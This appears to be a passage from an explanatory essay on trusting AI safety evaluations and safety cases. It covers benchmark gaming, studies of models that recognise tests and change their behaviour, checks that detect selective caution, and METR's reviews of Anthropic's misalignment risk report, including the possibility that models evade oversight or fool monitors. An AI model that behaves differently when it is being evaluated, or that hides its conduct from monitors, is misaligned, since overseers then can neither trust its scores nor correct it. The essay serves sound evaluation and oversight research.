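Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts imitate ordinary users who have bad intentions or are vulnerable, and that an expert attacker who adapted to one model would get many more unsafe replies. In an exploratory study by the company PRISM Eval, automated adjustment raised a prompt's success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A developer could therefore honestly earn a grade of Very Good with a model that a determined attacker would defeat easily.

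### Models that recognise a test

A model can game an evaluation without any decision by its developer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial manipulation out of its analysis because the models it studied were too weak for it, but warned that later models might be capable of it. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

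In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this kind of gaming. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. Some models applied the instruction to every request, while others applied it only to the category of harm where they were weakest or only when a particular phrase appeared.

When the caution applied throughout, the models' estimated ability to refuse harmful requests rose by a median of 1.69 logits, the unit of ability in item response theory. On a typical item that a model passes half the time, that rise would increase its chance of passing to 84%. Selective caution raised ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, which would increase the chance on the same item to around 57%.

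The researchers used two checks to detect what an average score can hide. Person-fit statistics flag a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones. The ability-shift check compares a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate.

| Where models were cautious | Person-fit flagged | Both checks together |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% | 94–97% |
| After a trigger phrase only | 97% | 94–97% |
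| Everywhere | 35% | 94–97% |

A model that is cautious only on some questions produces a lopsided pattern of answers, even though its total score hardly changes. If it is cautious on every question, its answers look like the normal pattern of a safer model, so person-fit statistics usually miss the caution. Comparison with an earlier estimate reveals it, but no such estimate exists for a model that has been this cautious in every test since its release.

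These rates come from about 30 runs in each row, and person-fit also flags 10% of honest models. If 10 models out of 200 were changing their behaviour, it might catch 9 of them and also flag 19 honest ones, so a flagged model needs further investigation before anyone concludes that it changed its behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

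### Higher or lower scores?

Evidence on whether models recognise tests without being prompted is newer and less clear. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research found several leading Chinese models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of test awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, adds that Chinese models had been near zero only months earlier.

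*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post from November (peralice, 2026), tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The findings come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

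OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than when making similar decisions in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the evaluation was testing substantially improved their results, and a wrong one substantially worsened them.

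The two findings may be consistent, because peralice's extra line also told the model what the benchmark measured. A model can do better on a test than in ordinary use if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, or worse if it guesses wrongly. Raters therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

### Choosing a defence

Raters have four main defences, and each one leaves something open.

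| Defence | Prevents or reveals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Prevents training on the test questions | Outsiders can't check the questions or the judging |
| Rotation | Limits the damage when questions leak | New questions may be easier or harder, which muddles comparisons over time |
| Registered submissions | Reveals how many variants a developer tried | Only covers tests that the rater controls |
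| Item-level release | Reveals odd patterns of answers, and the rater's own mistakes | Developers can train on whatever is released |

Requiring developers to register each run before seeing its result seems the best value, because it needs no secrecy and little money. If the rater published every registered run, readers would know whether a top score was the only attempt or the best of 27. Retesting the chosen variant on fresh questions would then remove most of the luck from its score.

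Keeping test questions secret limits outside scrutiny. The security company Gray Swan keeps the questions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private but publishes every result, so readers can compare the results but can't judge whether the questions were fair. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of such private evaluators, who hide some or all of their testing methods. Item-level data lets outsiders find problems that the rater missed. Stewart and colleagues could separate copyright from other harms in HarmBench only because they had each model's answer to each item. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* method (September 2026) audits benchmarks prompt by prompt.

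Published code and data can also omit information needed for an audit. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* says that anyone can use its published code and data to audit the leaderboard, but Singh and colleagues counted the private variants by collecting about 5,800 battles from the site themselves.

A rater could combine rotation with delayed release. MLCommons, for instance, could retire 4,000 of its 12,000 hidden prompts each year, publish them with every system's replies and the evaluators' verdicts, and write 4,000 new ones. Scores on the 8,000 prompts that stayed would show whether a change in a system's results came from the system or from the new prompts. Outsiders could check the published prompts, replies and verdicts for errors and suspicious patterns, although always for the previous year's test. An independent auditor could inspect the prompts that were still secret under a confidentiality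 agreement.

None of this settles whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. Hsu and Arnesen could compare evaluations with real use because OpenAI has records of both, which outside raters lack. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between a model's behavior in evaluations and in real use. If developers published this gap for each model, raters could better judge how far to trust a score, but the figure would come from the company they were scoring.

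## A single confidence level for a safety case

A developer that relies on a test result despite these doubts has to explain why the result should hold in real use. It can do this in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to write similar documents. Readers who can't check every step often want a single number or word that tells them how confident to be in the conclusion.

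### A chatbot for hospital patients

Suppose Birch wants to supply a hospital with a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The top claim of its safety case is that fewer than one in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers at this hospital will be dangerous. Three other claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to test questions are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | Pharmacists checked 3,000 answers and found none that was dangerous |
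| The test questions resemble those that patients ask | A comparison with a year of calls to the hospital pharmacy |
| The hospital will run the version that Birch tested | Version records and a block on automatic updates |

The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no dangerous answers. The argument is the reasoning that connects the three claims to the top one, and it depends on all three. If many patients write in Polish and the pharmacists tested only English, the top claim may be false even though the first claim is still true.

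### Ten claims at 95%

Real safety cases have many more claims. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true, and each has a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This may be lower than a reader would expect after seeing ten figures of 95%.

The claims may not be independent, though. If they are either all true or all false, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95. If no two are ever false at once, it is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. Given only the ten figures, the chance could therefore be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

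The 0.60 is the probability that the argument works as written, not the probability that the system is safe. Birch's chatbot could be safe even if the hospital ran an untested version, because that version might be just as good.

### Two arguments with the same weak point

A developer can also offer two arguments for the same claim, in case one fails. If each has a 0.9 chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99.

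Now suppose that one argument relies on benchmark results and the other on an outside team's attempts to break the model. Both assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If that assumption has a 0.92 chance of being true, each argument must have a 0.978 chance of succeeding when it is true, because 0.92 × 0.978 = 0.9. The chance that at least one argument is sound is then

0.92 × (1 − 0.022²) ≈ 0.92.

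The second argument has raised confidence by two points instead of nine. More arguments of this kind could never raise it above 0.92. The table keeps each argument at 0.9 and varies only the shared assumption:

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that at least one argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.990 |
| 0.98 | 0.973 |
| 0.95 | 0.947 |
| 0.92 | 0.920 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 |

In 2007 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and David Wright published a mathematical study of such "multi-legged" arguments. One leg was statistical testing and the other was verification, or checking software against its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut doubt about the system to a third. But they found that a second leg could lower confidence even when its evidence was entirely favourable.

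### Bayesian networks

Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to the ones it influences and a probability table for each quantity. When someone enters evidence about some of the quantities, the rules of probability give an updated confidence in all the others.

A small network with invented numbers can reproduce their surprising result. Before any tests, a model has a 70% chance of being safe. It then takes two tests, both marked by the same automatic grader, and there is a 10% chance that the grader is broken and passes everything.

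| Result | Safe model, working grader | Unsafe model, working grader | Broken grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy test | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Has no failures at all on a very hard test | 5% | 0.5% | 100% |

Passing the easy test raises the chance that the model is safe from 70% to 92%. A perfect result on the hard test then lowers it to 77%, because it casts doubt on the grader and therefore on the easy test too. A broken grader produces a perfect result every time, whereas even safe models seldom get one from a working grader. With a working grader, a perfect result is ten times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the grader were certain to work, the same two results would raise confidence to 99.5%.

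The network handles the shared grader correctly because somebody thought to include it. The accuracy of its answer depends on its structure and probabilities, and for a new kind of AI model most of the probabilities are guesses.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another approach, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. After a test, an assessor might assign a weight of 0.7 to "safe" and none to "unsafe", leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in safety is then 0.7, and its plausibility, the highest level that belief could reach with further evidence, is 1. An ordinary probability of 0.7 would imply a 0.3 chance that the system is unsafe, even though the test gave no evidence that it is.

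Under Dempster's rule, a second independent test of the same strength raises belief to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. The rule still gives 0.91 if the second test is the first one under another name.

The rule can also give odd results when sources conflict. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything on which the two disagree, so the combined result is 100% certainty that the patient has a tumour.

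### Counterexamples and replies

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. The proposers had mostly supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with experiments or historical data. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers.

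Averaging and multiplying can both give a misleading confidence level for a safety case. Suppose a case covers ten hazards. Nine have support of 0.95, and the tenth has zero because nobody has studied it. The average is still high, at 0.855. Multiplying would give zero, but it would also penalise authors who break their claims into smaller parts. If an author split one claim held at 0.95 into five parts and a reader gave each part 0.95, confidence in the claim would drop to 0.77, although nothing about the system had changed.

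Such counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often. Experts who combine evidence in their heads also make mistakes, as Dawes found, and nobody can inspect how they weigh it. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anybody relies on them to approve a critical system. This is a weaker claim than saying that confidence can't be quantified. Validation will be slow for catastrophic AI risks because there are hardly any outcomes to compare with the predictions.

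Users of Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, check the argument before calculating any probabilities. They first check that it is sound, meaning that the top claim follows if the supporting claims are true. They also search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. Any remaining doubts go on a separate list, and somebody has to consciously accept them. The case with the unexamined hazard would fail the first check, so its 0.855 would never reach a decision-maker. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

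In February 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier AI model wasn't capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but panellists built on the same model may share its mistakes.

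### Anthropic's case for "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes something close to a safety case about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Such a model could use its access inside an organisation to help bring about a catastrophe, and Anthropic rated this risk as low. The rating was very low in February, and Anthropic thought the evidence could plausibly still support the earlier rating. The new rating covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

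The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic judges that the misalignment it knows about will do little harm, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably contain most other problems. But if a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers itself only somewhat likely to be able to prevent a catastrophe.

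One part of the case has four steps: a misaligned model would try something harmful more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. If each step had a 0.9 chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 0.66.

Several claims also depend on the first of the eight, that models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading oversight. A clean record is good evidence of good behaviour only if a model couldn't have hidden bad behaviour. If this claim is wrong, the monitoring results, the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models all become less reassuring, much as the two arguments above failed together. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations. Its report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a model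 that could fool the monitors could presumably write a favourable review.

### Why METR agreed

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

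The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also reviewed Jurkovic and colleagues' text and could have vetoed its publication. It redacted nothing, and they didn't change any conclusions during that review.

Two people can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about how it will change. Suppose each of them estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities that a model is misaligned enough to attempt serious harm, that it is capable of succeeding, and that safeguards fail to stop it. The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from Anthropic or METR.

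| | Relies on alignment and safeguards | Relies on limited capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned enough to try | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Capable of succeeding | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Risk now** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| Risk if the next model's chance of being capable is 0.5 | 0.1% | 5% |

Both people would call today's risk low. For a more capable model, the first person's estimate would stay the same and the second's would be fifty times higher. The second person should therefore watch the capability tests most closely, while the first would learn more from a failed safeguard or a model caught deceiving its developer.

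Anthropic has released newer models since July, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Somebody who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic might assume that the agreement also covers these models, even though METR's main reason for agreeing is the one most likely to stop being true. Even a careful summary can omit that reason, as does the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although it mentions the criticism.

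### Five agreements with different weak points

METR has given different reasons for agreeing each time. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came first. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) assessed the risk that models would automate research and development (R&D), and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to that subject in November. The last column below is inferred from METR's reasons.

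| Review | METR's conclusion | Basis | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Experience with earlier models; limited capabilities | A much more capable model |
| March 2026, sabotage | Very low | Partly, weeks of public use without a major incident | A major incident |
| May 2026, automated R&D | Very low | METR's own tests; no public reports of the model automating a key field | A test or report showing that it can |
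| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Limited capabilities | A much more capable model |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Low | Included extensive non-public data | Evidence that AI is speeding up research more than METR thought |

METR came closest to disagreeing with Anthropic in the May review. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because better evidence had appeared since the model's release.

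In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning should come before the danger. A regulator deciding how soon to reassess the models would need to know that they may have crossed the threshold, and a rating of "low" doesn't convey that.

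### Evidence for the next user

People often reuse a conclusion for a purpose its authors didn't intend. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines why this can fail even when every study is sound. Two studies can be chained only if the first study's conclusion matches the second's starting point in system, kind of cases, conditions, outcome and period. METR's October verdict concerns catastrophic harm from particular models in July, so a hospital can't use it as a step in an argument about wrong doses from a chatbot built on a later model.

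Matching on all five points still isn't enough. In one of Reynolds's examples, AI systems with higher benchmark scores draft legal memos with fewer defects, and lawyers who review the drafts catch 90% of the defects. Suppose there are 100 defective drafts, 90 from a weak system and 10 from a strong one. The lawyers catch 86 of the weak system's defects, which are mostly invented citations, but only 4 of the strong system's, which are mostly missing cases that nothing on the page would reveal. The overall catch rate is 90%, so we would expect one of the strong system's defective drafts to slip through, but six do.

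An average can also discard the very information that the next user needs. Reynolds imagines 100 test items, scored before and after some change in conditions, and describes three states:

| State | What happens to the items | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A | No score changes | 0 |
| B | 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 |
| C | No score changes, but ten items carry an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after | 0 |

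A developer that wants to know whether its model got worse on average can honestly publish the zero, but a hospital that wants to know whether the model makes serious mistakes can't use it to tell C from A. Adding a measure of how much individual scores moved would reveal B but not C, because C's failures are stable.

State B occurs in practice. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons, each of one model on one benchmark. The median net change was under one percentage point, but individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. The comparisons shared questions and involved related models, so they are not 32 independent findings.

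Instead of a total, Reynolds would mark each claim separately as supported, defeated or unresolved. In a constructed example, a law firm accepts serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. It finds them in 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses (0.5%) and 18 of 200 on notice periods (9%). The pooled rate is 4.75%, so the firm would reject both uses. With separate rates, it could still approve the use on termination clauses.

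None of this requires a developer to publish everything. Reynolds accepts that some data is sensitive and suggests that independent auditors or secure access could preserve the detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of that arrangement. METR saw extensive private data and could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

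But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an auditor can't simply check a company's figures against an agreed procedure.

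### Do losses of validity multiply?

Tests of AI agents often have three stages: somebody generates tasks, a program simulates the user, and a judge scores the result. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes that the validity of the final score is at most the product of the validity of each stage. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains.

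That product depends on independence. Suppose a stage's validity is the share of results it leaves unspoiled. The three losses then allow quite different totals:

| Which results the three stages spoil | Share left unspoiled |
|---|---|
| Unrelated ones | 42% |
| The same ones, as far as possible | 70% |
| Different ones, as far as possible | 25% |

So 42% isn't a ceiling in general, because much more could survive if difficult tasks confuse the task generator, the simulated user and the judge alike.

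Caban expects the product of the stage estimates to overstate validity when one company's models run every stage, because the models share biases. A judge with the same blind spots as the task generator will miss faults, so the estimate for each stage may already be too high. Dependence can also make the product understate validity, because overlapping faults spoil fewer results in total.

Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged. In a study that Caban cites, simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. An average over both could be nearly right even though the score for each group was wrong, and it would mislead anyone who planned to use the agent only for hard tasks.

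Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. It can't yet give a total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examines, because nobody has suitably measured how reliable the judging stage is. The underlying warning is still sound. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks, and more agreement among judges would not fix that.

### Numbers and risk limits

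Stating confidence in words instead of numbers has its own problems. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. If two reviewers both write "low", nobody can tell whether they agree, whereas estimates of 0.1% and 2% would show the disagreement and prompt them to ask why.

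Numbers also make hidden assumptions easier to find. In the shared-assumption example, only someone trying to calculate the second argument's contribution could have noticed that it added two points instead of nine. An author who multiplies ten figures of 0.95 has to say whether the claims are independent, and may discover that five of them rest on the same test.

A decision-maker with a risk limit needs a number as well. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and a developer is 99% confident that its model's risk is below 1 in 10,000. The developer seems to have met the limit with room to spare. But in 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues showed how to take account of the remaining doubt. If a claim that the chance of failure is at most x carries a doubt of y, the overall chance of failure could be as high as

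x + y − xy.

With x = 0.0001 and y = 0.01, the result is about 1%, ten times the regulator's limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. To meet the limit this way, the developer would need to be more than 99.9% confident in its case.

The formula assumes the worst case, that a catastrophe is certain if the claim is false. The developer might reply that the chance of catastrophe would be only 5% even if the claim were false, which brings the total down to about 0.06%, within the limit. The regulator can now ask for evidence for that 5%. With only the word "low", the regulator might never have discovered that the decision depended on that figure.

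A single confidence level should come with a range and the assumptions that would change it most. METR's October verdict would be much more useful to later readers with one more sentence, saying that the rating is low mainly because these models aren't capable enough and should be reassessed when tests show that they are.
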